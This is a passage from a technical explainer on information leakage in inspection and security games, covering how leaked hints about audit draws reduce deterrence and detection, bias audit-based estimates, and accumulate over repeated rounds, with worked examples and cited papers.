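If the inspector leaves no trace, r is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary threshold of 0.167. With the original sign, r is 0.44 and the required rate is about 0.31, so deterrence requires nearly twice as many audits. The inspector could instead keep the audit rate at 0.2 if the penalty rose from 5 to 9. If some trace never appears before an audit, r is zero, and no penalty or audit rate below 1 is enough to deter violations. The formula also assumes that the channel stays the same when audits become more frequent.

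### What the audits report

Leaks also distort estimates of how common violations are. The inspector in the worked example finds violations in 40% of its audits, although they occur in 80% of periods. D limits the size of this error.

Let v₁ be the violation rate in audited periods and v₀ the rate in the others. The overall rate is εv₁ + (1 − ε)v₀, and the audits show only v₁, so they understate the overall rate by

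(1 − ε)(v₀ − v₁) ≤ (1 − ε)D.

The inequality holds because violating is an event that depends on the trace, and the probability of any such event can differ by at most D between the two kinds of period. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves in general that (1 − ε)D is the worst-case understatement and that no procedure that uses only audit results can avoid it. The worked example reaches this worst case, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An inspector who knows only that 0.153 bits leak can bound D by 0.575, and would conclude that the true violation rate may be up to 46 percentage points higher than the audits suggest.

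Statisticians have a similar problem when researchers look at their data before deciding what to report. As in an audit, a sample gives a reliable estimate only if it is independent of the choice. Banerjee (2026) proves in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection* that the choice raises a confidence interval's error rate by at most an average total variation distance, which is itself at most √(I/2). In one of Banerjee's simulations, a researcher calculates 50 averages whose true values are all zero and reports an interval only for the largest. The interval should contain the true value 95% of the time but does so only 28% of the time. When the researcher chooses from a noisy version of the averages, the interval contains the true value 93% of the time.

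More audits don't correct the bias. If the inspector raises the audit rate from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability of an audit when there is no sign is still only 0.16, so the inspectee keeps violating whenever it sees no sign. The true violation rate falls only to 75%, and audits still find violations 40% of the time, because that figure depends on the sign and not on the audit rate. The larger sample makes the inspector's estimate more precise, but the estimate stays well below the true rate. At an audit rate of 0.32, the inspectee stops violating and audits find no violations. However, audits at a rate of 0.2 would also find none if the inspectee could foresee every audit, even though it would then be violating in 80% of periods.

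## How an inspector should randomize when part of the choice leaks

An inspector who expects its audit draw to leak can randomize differently so that the inspectee gains less from the leak. To find the best way to randomize, game theorists include the leak in the game. The inspector chooses a mix (a probability for each possible plan) and draws one plan from it. The inspectee learns something about that plan and then acts.

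Alon, Emek and colleagues study a general version in *Adversarial Leakage in Games* (2013). The inspector picks at random from m plans, each of which either catches a given violation or misses it. The inspectee knows the probability of each plan and always attempts one violation, so the model covers detection but not the choice to comply. Before acting, the inspectee learns b yes-or-no facts about the chosen plan. In the paper's strong model, the inspectee chooses which facts to learn after studying the probabilities.

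### One site out of eight

Suppose the inspector visits one of eight sites, chosen uniformly at random, and the inspectee violates at one site of its choice. With no leak, the inspector catches the violation one time in eight. If the inspectee learns whether the inspector will visit site 1, it can avoid detection entirely by violating at site 2 when the answer is yes and at site 1 when the answer is no. The inspector's choice has three bits of entropy, but this leak reveals only 0.54 bits on average because the answer is usually no.

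Any other question about the inspector's site helps the inspectee just as much, provided the answer is yes for some sites and no for others. The inspectee learns from the answer which group of sites the inspector is in and violates in the other. The inspector can't prevent this, whatever probabilities it uses to choose sites.

An inspector with more staff loses detection power more gradually. If it covers four of the eight sites, chosen at random, it catches half of all violations. With b leaked bits, the inspectee can list 2^b sites and identify one that the inspector has left uncovered, if there is one. The inspector then catches the violation only if it covers every site on the list.

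| Bits learned | Sites on the list | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 21% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 0% |

### How quickly detection falls

The same method works in any game of this kind. Let q be the detection rate that the inspector's best mix guarantees when nothing leaks. Alon and colleagues prove that with b leaked bits, the inspectee can hold the detection rate to q^(2^b) or less, whatever mix the inspector uses. One bit lowers the limit to q², and each further bit squares it again.

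The proof builds the list one violation at a time. For any mix, some violation escapes with probability at least 1 − q, because no mix can guarantee more than q. The inspectee puts that violation on the list and sets aside every plan that misses it. The remaining plans, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1, form another mix, so some violation also escapes that mix with probability at least 1 − q. The inspectee adds it to the list and repeats. After 2^b steps, the plans that catch everything on the list have a combined probability of at most q^(2^b). The b bits are just enough to identify a violation on the list that will escape, if there is one.

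When q^(2^b) is below 1/m, the detection rate falls to zero. Suppose the inspector uses all m plans equally often. A plan that caught every violation on the list would have probability 1/m, which exceeds the limit of q^(2^b). Every plan therefore misses at least one violation on the list, so the same list works for the inspectee however the inspector mixes the plans. With a million plans and a detection rate of q = 50%, the inspectee needs only five bits to avoid detection, although identifying the plan would take about 20.

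Inspectors who rarely miss a violation can tolerate more leakage. If each violation escapes with probability at most ε when nothing leaks, then leaking b yes-or-no facts raises this to at most 2^b × ε, even if the inspector keeps the same mix. The facts have 2^b possible combinations of answers, and the inspectee chooses one violation for each. Each escapes with probability at most ε, so the chance that any of them would escape is at most 2^b × ε. The miracle theorem gives the same bound, because b yes-or-no facts have a min-capacity of at most b bits. The bound also applies to an inspectee that may comply, because if an undetected violation earns 1, the inspectee's expected gain can't exceed its chance of escape.

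Together, the two results produce a sharp change when b is close to log₂(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, that is about 10 bits:

| Bits learned | Detection rate the inspector can guarantee | Highest detection rate possible in any such game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 74.4% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 35.9% |
| 12 | 0% | 1.7% |

The middle column is exact for an inspector who covers all but one of 1,000 sites. By comparison, the square-root bound rules nothing out once three bits have leaked.

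The mix of plans that is best without a leak can also fail completely when one bit leaks. In one of Alon and colleagues' examples, there are 14 possible violations. Plan A catches seven of them and plan B catches the other seven, so tossing a coin between A and B guarantees a 50% detection rate, the best of any mix. But one leaked bit can reveal which plan was chosen, which reduces detection to zero. The inspector also has seven other plans that catch only six violations each, but for any two violations, at least one of these plans catches both. Choosing among these seven at random guarantees 43% detection with no leak and at least 14% after one bit leaks. An inspector who expects a leak should therefore use plans that overlap, even though detection is slightly worse when nothing leaks.

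### Knowing which facts leak

When part of the inspector's choice leaks, it matters which side reveals its mix first, unlike in an ordinary game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In Alon and colleagues' weak model, the leaking facts are fixed in advance, and the inspector knows them when choosing its mix.

Suppose the inspector who covers four of eight sites knows that the inspectee can see whether it covers site 1. It can then cover site 1 every time and choose the other three sites at random. The inspectee still sees site 1 but learns nothing from it. This defense works only if the inspector is right about which site leaks:

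| Inspector's mix | No leak | Site 1 leaks | Inspectee chooses what leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four sites | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| Site 1 and any three others | 43% | 43% | 14% |

The inspector's best mix of plans is also easy to find in the weak model. For each possible set of answers, the inspector works out how well it could do using only plans that produce those answers. It then uses only plans from the best group, so the leaking facts are the same whichever plan it picks.

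Alon and colleagues prove that in some large games, a forewarned inspector loses almost no power until the number of leaked bits, b, comes close to log₂ log₂ m, whereas in the strong model every bit squares the detection rate. To see why, suppose that the inspector did badly within every group of plans. The inspectee would then have a strong reply to each set of answers, or 2^b replies in all. But in a large enough random game, some plan does well against all 2^b replies, including the one meant for its own group, so the inspector can't do badly in every group.

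The protection ends abruptly: a few more leaked bits bring detection to zero in the weak model too, because a list that defeats every plan works whether or not the inspector knows about it. The threshold is also low, since log₂ log₂ m is only 4.3 for a million plans.

In the strong model, the inspector can compute its best mix efficiently when the number of bits, b, is small and fixed. Otherwise, even roughly approximating the best mix is NP-hard, because the inspector would need to determine whether some list of 2^b violations defeats every plan, which is a version of the standard set cover problem.

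### Guards and a watched target

Security games resemble Alon and colleagues' model, but the payoffs can differ between targets. A defender assigns guards to targets, and an attacker chooses one target to attack. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can see whether one particular target has a guard. In their example with four targets and two guards, the defender gains 1 from an attack on target 1 or 2 if it has a guard and loses 2 if it doesn't. For target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 with a guard and loses 1 without one. With no leak, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 each two-thirds of the time and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time. Its expected payoff is then zero whichever target the attacker chooses.

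Many mixes produce these frequencies, and without a leak they are equally good. If the attacker can see target 1, they are not:

| Defender's mix | Payoff with no leak | Payoff if target 1 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | 0 | −1.33 |
| All six possible pairs, with the same frequencies for each target | 0 | −0.89 |
| Always target 1, plus target 2 (5/9 of the time), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

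The mix that always guards target 1 is the best possible against this leak. As in the weak model, the defender keeps the leaked fact constant, so observing that target 1 is guarded tells the attacker nothing new. The other two mixes both reveal 0.92 bits, but the attacker gains more from the mix with only two pairs, because seeing whether target 1 is guarded then reveals the whole assignment. The best mix is less random than the mix with six pairs, with 1.44 bits of entropy compared with 2.34.

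Without a leak, the defender only has to decide how often to guard each target. With a leak, it must also decide how often to guard each pair of targets together, because this determines what the attacker can infer. Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best mix is then NP-hard, even when only one target leaks and any guard can protect any target. They show that an efficient method would also find the most densely connected group of a given size in any network. The problem becomes manageable if the defender can narrow the possible leaks to a few targets.

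Xu and colleagues tested several methods on data about checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and on random games with 20 targets and 10 guards. A leak from a single target caused a large loss for a defender who ignored it. Planning for the leak cut that loss to about half in the random games and to 65% in the airport data. When only five of the 20 targets could leak, the best mix did almost as well as with no leak.

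### Randomizing against an unknown leak

An inspector usually doesn't know what the inspectee can see. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, propose a mix for this case. The defender first works out how often to guard each target as if nothing leaked, then uses the highest-entropy mix with those frequencies. In the four-target example, this mix would give the defender a payoff of −0.91 if target 1 leaked, which is much better than −1.33 but far from the −0.33 available to a defender who knew about the leak.

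When guards are limited, seeing whether one target is guarded always reveals something about the others, a problem called the "curse of correlation". Standard algorithms make this worse by randomizing over only a few plans to save computing time. In one example, two rangers choose at random among three plans for patrolling four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon.

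When patrol schedules have more entropy, the rangers' early positions reveal less about their later ones. In simulated patrols of nine areas over nine time steps, attackers who saw six of the areas at the start did only slightly better than attackers who saw none. For air marshals on 100 flights, the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws, while a standard algorithm used 53 different schedules on average.

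In the same experiments, a mix designed for a specific leak beat the maximum-entropy mix only when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. It did worse when the defender was unsure of the target, or when the attacker had tricked the defender into expecting a leak that didn't exist. Maximum entropy is therefore a sensible default, and an inspector should depart from it only with good evidence about what the inspectee sees. Drawing plans from the maximum-entropy mix can be computationally hard, but Xu and colleagues give efficient methods for small numbers of patrollers and for round-trip flights.

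These experiments used zero-sum games, in which any information the attacker gets hurts the defender. Audits are different because the inspector would usually rather prevent a violation than catch one. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues study defenders who gain by deliberately revealing part of their choice. Suppose the inspector in the worked example can audit only 15% of the time, so the inspectee violates in every period. The inspector then starts parking a marked van in town before every audit and in 88% of the periods without one. The van appears in 90% of periods, and when it does, the probability of an audit is 1/6, which is just high enough for the inspectee to comply. The inspectee violates only in the other 10% of periods, when it knows that no audit is coming. Its average gain is still 0.10 per period, but violations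 fall by 90%.

### Hiding which routine is in use

An inspector can also randomize how it produces traces. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two oracles, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. Someone who knows which oracle is speaking can work out the answer to a yes-or-no question from either one's reply. But if a hidden coin toss decides which oracle replies, the reply gives no information about the answer.

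The inspector in the worked example can use the same trick. Under its normal routine, the unfamiliar car appears outside the hotel with probability 0.6 before an audit and 0.1 otherwise, which is worth 0.32 per period to the inspectee. A decoy routine that swaps these probabilities would be worth 0.38 if used alone, because the car would then be more likely to appear when no audit is coming. If the inspector tosses a hidden coin each period to choose between the routines, the car appears with probability 0.35 whether or not an audit is coming, and the inspectee gains nothing. Any share of decoy periods between 36% and 57% keeps the inspectee compliant, although the car still leaks some information unless the share is exactly half.

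If the inspectee can tell which routine is in use, the coin toss no longer helps. The inspectee then gains 0.32 in half of the periods and 0.38 in the other half, or 0.35 on average. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018) call this visible choice in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*. They prove that the attacker's payoff is the average of its payoffs from the separate channels when the choice of channel is visible, and at most that average, often less, when the choice is hidden. The payoff under hidden choice is therefore convex in the defender's mix. In ordinary game theory, a mix is worth the average of its parts, so these games need their own theory. They still have equilibria, and the 2022 paper gives an algorithm for finding the defender's best mix.

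The 2018 paper works through an example that fits an inspector with two travel routines and an inspectee with one lookout. The inspector audits half the time. The lookout can watch either the hotel or the train station, and the table gives the inspectee's chance of guessing correctly whether an audit is coming:

| | Lookout at the hotel | Lookout at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Routine A | 50% | 100% |
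| Routine B | 100% | 67% |

If the inspectee knows the routine before it posts the lookout, it can always tell whether there will be an audit. If it learns the routine only afterwards, the inspector should use routine A 40% of the time, which limits the inspectee to being right 80% of the time. If it never learns the routine, the inspector should use A 57% of the time, and the inspectee is right only 71% of the time. Keeping the routine secret helps because the same trace at the station points to an audit under one routine and usually to no audit under the other. If the inspector can also see where the lookout is before choosing a routine, it can reduce the inspectee's accuracy to 50%, no better than a blind guess.

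An inspector sometimes does better by favoring some routines over others than by choosing among them all equally often. Alvim and colleagues consider a program that checks a three-bit password one bit at a time and stops at the first error, so its running time reveals how far a guess got. Checking the bits in a random order hides some of this information. If all passwords are equally likely, the defender should use all six orders equally often. But if the attacker already knows the first bit, the defender does better by never using two of the orders, which lowers the attacker's chance of guessing the password from 58.3% to 56.3%. Uncertainty about the order helps the defender only as far as it keeps the attacker uncertain about the password.

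For the choice to stay hidden, every routine must also produce the same kinds of trace. If the decoy car is a different model from the inspector's own, anyone who sees a car can tell which routine is in use. The inspector also has to toss the coin again each period, or the inspectee will gradually work out which routine is in use.

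## How leakage adds up over many audits

The same weekly trace can harm an inspector far more if they keep one draw all year than if they make a fresh draw every week. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) analyze the two cases separately in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*. One of their examples is Crowds, a protocol for sending messages anonymously. Each run has its own secret when different people send messages, but if one person has to resend a message because a connection broke, every run leaks information about the same sender.

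### Fresh draws

Let X₁ to X_T be the draws for T periods, and let Y be all the traces they leave. The chain rule splits the total leak into one term for each period:

I(X₁, …, X_T; Y) = Σ I(X_t; Y | X₁, …, X_{t−1}).

The term for period t is the information the traces give about that period's draw to someone who already knows all the earlier draws. If the draws are independent and each trace depends only on its own period's draw, this term is the leak from that period alone, so the total leak is the sum of the single-period leaks. In the worked example, the sign leaks about 8 of the 37.5 bits in the 52-week series of draws.

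The total also limits how much the inspectee can gain. Suppose the inspector in the earlier two-site game now tosses a fair coin each round to choose a site. With no leak, half the violations escape detection. By Pinsker's inequality, b bits of information about the current toss raise the inspectee's chance of escape by at most √(b × ln 2 / 2).

Now let b₁ to b_T be the bits that the inspectee has in each round when it acts. When the tosses are independent, the chain rule guarantees that these add up to no more than the total leak, B. This is true even if one trace reveals something about several rounds, or if the inspectee learns the result of every past audit. For a fixed total, a sum of square roots is largest when all the terms are equal, so

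extra evasions ≤ Σ √(b_t × ln 2 / 2) ≤ √(T × B × ln 2 / 2).

With 1,000 rounds and a total leak of 10 bits, the limit is about 59 extra evasions. The actual number depends on how the bits are spread:

| Rounds that leak | Bits in each | Extra evasions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 59 |

If a clerk fully reveals ten tosses, the inspectee escapes detection in all ten rounds, but this is only five more than it would have escaped anyway. A faint hint in every round gives it nearly twelve times as many extra escapes. The last row also shows that the limit is almost exact when the leak is spread evenly across rounds.

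### Leakage budgets

An inspector can turn the formula around to find a leakage budget. To keep the number of extra evasions below E over T rounds, it is enough that

B ≤ 2E² / (T × ln 2).

To keep extra evasions to at most 10 in 1,000 rounds, the total leakage budget is 0.29 bits. With the same limit over 10,000 rounds, it falls to 0.029 bits, because the inspectee can spread the same information over more rounds. If the inspector accepts extra evasions in a fixed share of rounds, the budget per round does not depend on the number of rounds. It is 0.0003 bits for a 1% share and 0.007 bits for 5%.

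These budgets are strict because they cover the most harmful way of spreading the leak. If the inspector knows that the only leak is a clerk who sometimes reveals a toss completely, it can allow 20 bits of leakage for the same 10 extra evasions.

The inspectee's gain from leakage is easier to limit when it can comply and the inspector audits more often than the deterrence threshold requires. In the worked example, the audit rate is 0.2 and the threshold is 1/6, so a trace is useless to the inspectee unless it lowers the audit probability below 1/6. Calculating the gain for every possible posterior shows that it is at most 9.1 times the relative entropy, in bits, between the posterior and the prior. Mutual information is the average of that relative entropy, so the inspectee's total gain is at most 9.1 × B, however many rounds there are.

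Suppose 0.1 bits leak over 1,000 periods. At an audit rate of 0.2, the inspectee can gain at most 0.91 in total. At a rate of 1/6, the square-root limit applies instead, and the inspectee could gain about 13 from a faint hint in every period. An inspector who expects small leaks over a long time should avoid auditing at exactly the threshold rate, even though it is the lowest rate that deters an inspectee with no information.

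### Surviving a run of violations

Sometimes a single detected violation ends the matter, for example because the inspectee loses its license. The inspectee then cares about its chance of surviving a whole run of violations. In the worked example, a violation timed without looking for the sign escapes with probability 0.8, and one committed when there is no sign escapes with probability 0.9. The difference grows quickly:

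| Violations | Chance that all escape, without the sign | Chance that all escape, using the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 12% |

On average, the inspectee commits four undetected violations before its first failure if it ignores the sign, and nine if it uses the sign. Each violation multiplies the relative advantage of using the sign by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is 0.170 bits per violation, which equals the pointwise leakage from the absence of a sign.

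In the two-site game, where the inspectee can't wait for a better moment, the chance of survival equals the vulnerability. To survive ten rounds, the inspectee must guess ten coin tosses correctly. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that min-entropy leakage adds exactly when the secrets are independent, because the chances of guessing them multiply. The faint hint described earlier leaks 0.01 bits of mutual information per round and raises the chance of escape from 50% to 55.9%. Over ten rounds, it leaks only 0.1 bits but triples the chance of survival, from about 0.10% to 0.30%.

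Min-entropy leakage doesn't always add up in this way when one draw affects the next. Suppose the inspector still audits 20% of the time overall, but the audit rate is 10% in the week after an audit and 22.5% in the week after no audit. Over two weeks, the sign then leaks 0.19 bits of min-entropy instead of 0.14. Kawamoto and colleagues derive a limit for dependent secrets, but it is loose, at 1.31 bits in this case. The limit also applies only if draws that are possible separately are possible together. A quota of one audit in five weeks, for example, violates this condition because it rules out audits in both the first week and the second.

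### A secret that the inspector reuses

In the earlier example, the inspector picks one weekday in January and audits on that day all year, while the inspectee watches for the familiar sign on Tuesdays.

The total leak can't exceed the entropy of the secret. Here the secret is whether Tuesday is the audit day, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so no number of Tuesdays can leak more than that. Adding up the weekly leaks would overstate the total, giving 8 bits after a year. The table shows the actual totals.

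| Tuesdays watched | Mutual information (bits) | Sum of single-week leaks (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) | Best guess correct | Gain on the latest Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.15 | 0.585 | 84% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.31 | 0.722 | 86% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.479 | 0.76 | 0.873 | 93% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 1.5 | 0.950 | 98% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.708 | 3.1 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 0.79 |
| No limit | 0.722 | No limit | 1 | 100% | 0.80 |

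By the twentieth Tuesday, hardly any new information leaks, but the inspectee gains almost as much as it would with perfect foresight. Over 52 Tuesdays it gains about 39, compared with about 17 if the inspector made a fresh draw each week. Picking a new weekday every four weeks would reduce the gain to about 25.

When a secret is reused, the square-root bound must therefore count what the inspectee knows about it in every round, including anything learned earlier. Suppose the inspector in the two-site game tosses the coin once and visits the same site for 1,000 rounds. If the inspectee learns the result at the start, it evades detection every time, which gives it 500 extra evasions. It knows one bit about the draw in each of the 1,000 rounds, so B = 1,000 and the correct limit is 589. Counting the bit only once would set B = 1 and give a limit of 19, which is too low.

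Neyman's *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (2012) proves a square-root bound for a reused secret, using Pinsker's inequality, the concavity of the square root and the chain rule. For a secret with an entropy of H nats, the changes in an observer's probabilities over k rounds add up to at most √(2kH) on average. This limits how far the observer's beliefs move, but not how much the observer earns, because an inspectee that has learned the coin toss keeps profiting after its beliefs stop changing.

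Neyman's result is more useful for calculating how much a secret is worth to its owner. It comes from the theory of repeated games in which only one player knows the true state and the other learns about it from that player's actions. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed this theory in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. In these games, the informed player's average payoff over k rounds can exceed its long-run value by at most √(2H/k) times the largest possible payoff. For a one-bit secret and payoffs no larger than 1, the excess is at most 0.037 per round over 1,000 rounds. Neyman also shows that the bound has the right order of magnitude when the secret has many possible values, so a better proof could improve only the constant.

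### How fast the uncertainty disappears

The remaining uncertainty about a reused secret shrinks exponentially. The rate depends on how easily an observer can tell apart the traces that two values of the secret produce. For two distributions of traces, P₁ and P₀, the measure is the Chernoff information:

C(P₁, P₀) = −min log₂ Σ P₁(y)^λ P₀(y)^(1−λ),

where the sum runs over the traces y and the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1.

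For the sign, the sum is 0.6^λ × 0.1^(1−λ) + 0.4^λ × 0.9^(1−λ). It reaches its minimum of 0.844 when λ is about 0.54, so the Chernoff information is about 0.24 bits per observation.

This figure limits the inspectee's chance of guessing wrong. For each possible record of signs after n Tuesdays, a is the probability that Tuesday is the audit day and the inspectee sees that record, and b is the probability that Tuesday isn't the audit day and the inspectee sees the same record. The inspectee picks the likelier explanation, so its chance of being wrong is the sum of the smaller of a and b over all possible records. The smaller of two numbers is never more than a^λ × b^(1−λ). Because the weekly signs are independent once the audit day is fixed, the sum of these products is at most 0.844 to the power n. The chance of a wrong guess therefore falls by at least about 16% per Tuesday in the long run,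 so it at least halves about every four weeks.

The records that are hardest for the inspectee to interpret have a sign on about 31% of Tuesdays. In relative entropy, they are equally far from the 60% rate the inspectee would expect if Tuesday were the audit day and the 10% rate they would expect if it were not. The Chernoff information can also be defined as this shared distance, which here is 0.24 bits per observation.

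A less frequent sign delays discovery but does not prevent it. If the sign appears before an audit with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, the Chernoff information is 0.049 bits, and the uncertainty takes about 20 Tuesdays to halve. The inspector could then keep the same audit day about five times as long before losing the same amount of secrecy.

When the secret has more than two possible values, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines the rate. An inspectee that watches all five weekdays can distinguish a Tuesday inspector from a Wednesday inspector by their behavior on those two days. The same holds for any other pair of days, and the Chernoff information for each pair is 0.49 bits per week. If the inspectee watches only on Tuesdays, it can never tell the other four days apart, so the leakage cannot exceed 0.722 of the 2.32 bits in the choice of weekday.

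### Composition theorems

A composition theorem relates the leak from many observations to the leak from each one. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2021) starts from two results. If the traces are independent once the secret is fixed, total mutual information and total maximal leakage are each at most the sum of their values for the individual traces. The paper calls these theorems weak because the sum keeps growing while the true leak levels off, as in the table above.

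Their stronger theorem describes that leveling off for repeated observations through the same channel. Mutual information approaches the entropy of the secret, and maximal leakage approaches the logarithm of the number of possible values. Both gaps close exponentially, at a rate equal to the smallest Chernoff information between any two values. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) extends the result to a wide family of measures that includes min-entropy leakage and g-leakage. For some of these, the Chernoff rate is only a guaranteed minimum. The choice of measure matters a great deal for a single audit but much less for a secret the inspector has used for a long time.

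The theorem describes the long run, and Wu and colleagues warn that the bounds in their proofs are often far apart when the number of observations is moderate. In the Tuesday example, the remaining entropy falls by a factor of 6.6 between the tenth and twentieth observations, while the Chernoff rate alone would give a factor of 5.5. An inspector who plans to reuse a secret for only a few weeks should calculate the leak directly.

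The leak from an individual record can also go down. A sign on the first Tuesday raises the probability that Tuesday is the audit day from 0.2 to 0.6, but a second Tuesday without a sign lowers it to 0.4. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example, in which two contradictory answers to a survey question return an observer to its original estimate. On average, however, an extra observation never reduces the leak.

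Even the weak theorem for mutual information and maximal leakage fails if the traces depend on each other other than through the secret. Kawamoto and colleagues give an example with a random bit and a second bit that is the exclusive OR of the first bit and the secret. Suppose an inspector picks a red or a blue car at random. Before an audit, the inspector parks the red car in front of the hotel or the blue car behind it, and at other times does the reverse. Neither the color nor the parking place reveals anything alone, but together they reveal whether an audit is coming. The chain rule gives the correct total, I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁), where the second term is what the second trace adds for someone who has already seen the first.

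When a draw is reused, observations that each have zero min-entropy leakage can still leak information together. At an audit rate of 0.2, the weaker sign has a min-entropy leakage of zero, and the total stays at zero over any number of fresh draws. But if the draw is reused, seeing the sign twice in a row raises the audit probability to 69% and changes the best guess, so the two observations together leak 0.018 bits.

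Maximal leakage avoids this problem. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) explains that it depends on which values of the secret are possible, but not on how likely each one is. The first trace changes the inspectee's probabilities for the secret, but this does not raise the limit on what the second trace can leak. The sum of the leaks is therefore a valid upper limit on the total leakage, even when the inspectee uses each trace to decide what to observe next.

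Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, turn this sum into a guarantee about individual records. With probability at least 1 − δ, no value of the secret becomes more than (1/δ) × 2^L times as likely as before, where L is the total maximal leakage. Suppose an inspector draws a yearly list of sites from a billion equally likely lists, and a rival who wants to learn the whole list checks ten sites for the familiar sign. Each check has a maximal leakage of 0.585 bits, so the total is at most 5.85 bits. With probability at least 99%, no list then has more than about a six-in-a-million chance of being the real one.

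The guarantee would not reassure the inspector about any particular site, because each inspectee may need only a small part of the secret, however large it is. The manager of one site needs only the answer to a yes-or-no question, not the whole list, and 20 observations would usually settle that question.

Budgets that tolerate rare failures can also break down when an observer merges traces. Saeidian and colleagues describe a secret with four equally likely values. With probability 0.9, the trace raises the probability of any value by a factor of at most 10/9, and otherwise by a factor of 4. An inspector might promise that the factor is at most 10/9 in nine cases out of ten. But if an observer merges each revealing trace with a harmless one, the factor is always 6/5, which exceeds the promised limit. Merging traces can't raise the average leak, but it can spread a rare large leak over many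 cases. The limit based on total maximal leakage still holds after merging.

### Inspectees that choose what to watch

An inspectee with one lookout can't watch everything, but it can use what it has seen to decide where to look next. Adapting from one round to the next doesn't help if the draws are fresh and independent and the inspectee already knows the channel. In that case, the inspectee does best by using its best observation post every round. The inspector can keep using the per-round bounds, as long as it calculates the leak for that post.

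When a secret is reused, an inspectee can learn much more by choosing each observation based on the results of earlier ones. Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate this in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* with a secret in one of N envelopes, where each of the others contains the number of the right one. For an inspector, the secret might be an audit plan kept in one of 20 regional offices, with a notice in each of the others giving its location. An inspectee that follows the notice needs at most two visits, whereas a list of visits fixed in advance would have to include nearly every office.

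Boreale and Pampaloni prove that a fixed plan never needs to be more than n times as long as an adaptive plan to match it, where n is the number of different observations available. The fixed plan repeats each kind of observation as many times as the adaptive plan could need it. The proof assumes that the secret stays the same and that the result of each observation depends only on the secret. If the results contain no random noise, the fixed plan needs to make each observation only once.

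With unlimited time, adaptive and fixed plans leak the same amount, because both can eventually separate all, and only, the values of the secret that produce different traces. In one of Boreale and Pampaloni's examples, an attacker tries to find a person's record among those of ten anonymous hospital patients by asking for the person's postcode, age and discharge date. An adaptive plan with two questions yields 2.45 bits. Asking all three questions in a fixed order yields 2.92 bits, the maximum, because two pairs of patients have the same answers to all three questions.

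The attacker can find the best plan for a limited number of observations by working backwards from the last one. The value of an observation is its immediate leak plus the average value of the best plan that can follow it. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so this is practical only for short plans.

For the inspector with a fixed weekday, the inspectee gains little at first by choosing which day to watch based on what it has already seen. Suppose it can watch one day a week for two weeks. If it watches on Tuesday and then on Wednesday, it gains 0.302 bits about the audit day. If it starts with Tuesday, then watches Tuesday again if it saw a sign and Wednesday if it didn't, it gains 0.324 bits. Under either plan, it has a 39% chance of naming the audit day correctly.

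Over a longer period, the benefit of adapting depends on how many possibilities remain. In *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods* (2008), Hayashi proves that adapting does not improve the exponential rate when there are only two. The inspectee can achieve the same rate by repeating the observation with the largest Chernoff information. In *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012), Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli show that adapting can be strictly better with three possibilities, because the best observation depends on which possibilities are still plausible.

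In the five-weekday case, a lookout who rotates through the days sees something useful about any given pair of days in only two weeks out of five, so the uncertainty shrinks at a rate of about 0.10 bits per week. An adaptive lookout can concentrate on the leading candidates, but by Hayashi's theorem, no plan can distinguish even two of the days at a rate above 0.24 bits per week. Adapting can therefore speed up the discovery by a factor of at most about 2.5. An inspector who doesn't know how cleverly the inspectee chooses its observations can use the higher rate to decide how often to pick a new day.

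## Long-run detection when the inspector's source of randomness leaks

An inspectee may learn some of the randomness behind an inspector's choice instead of the choice itself. Suppose an inspector tosses a coin thousands of times and uses the recorded results to decide which of two sites to visit in each round. A clerk tells the inspectee half of the results. If the inspector uses one toss per round, each leaked result reveals a visit. But the inspector can combine many tosses into each choice, so that knowing half of them isn't enough to predict it. Game theorists have calculated how often such an inspector can catch violations over many rounds.

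### Detection from a limited supply of randomness

Their model is a repeated zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round, the inspector observes a new value of a random source X, and the inspectee observes a trace Y that may depend on it. The pairs (X, Y) are independent from round to round, and both sides know their distribution. Both sides then act, and each sees what the other did. The inspector has no other randomness, so its observations so far determine its action.

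The solution starts from a single round. Let J(h) be the best payoff the inspector can secure with a mix of actions whose entropy is at most h bits:

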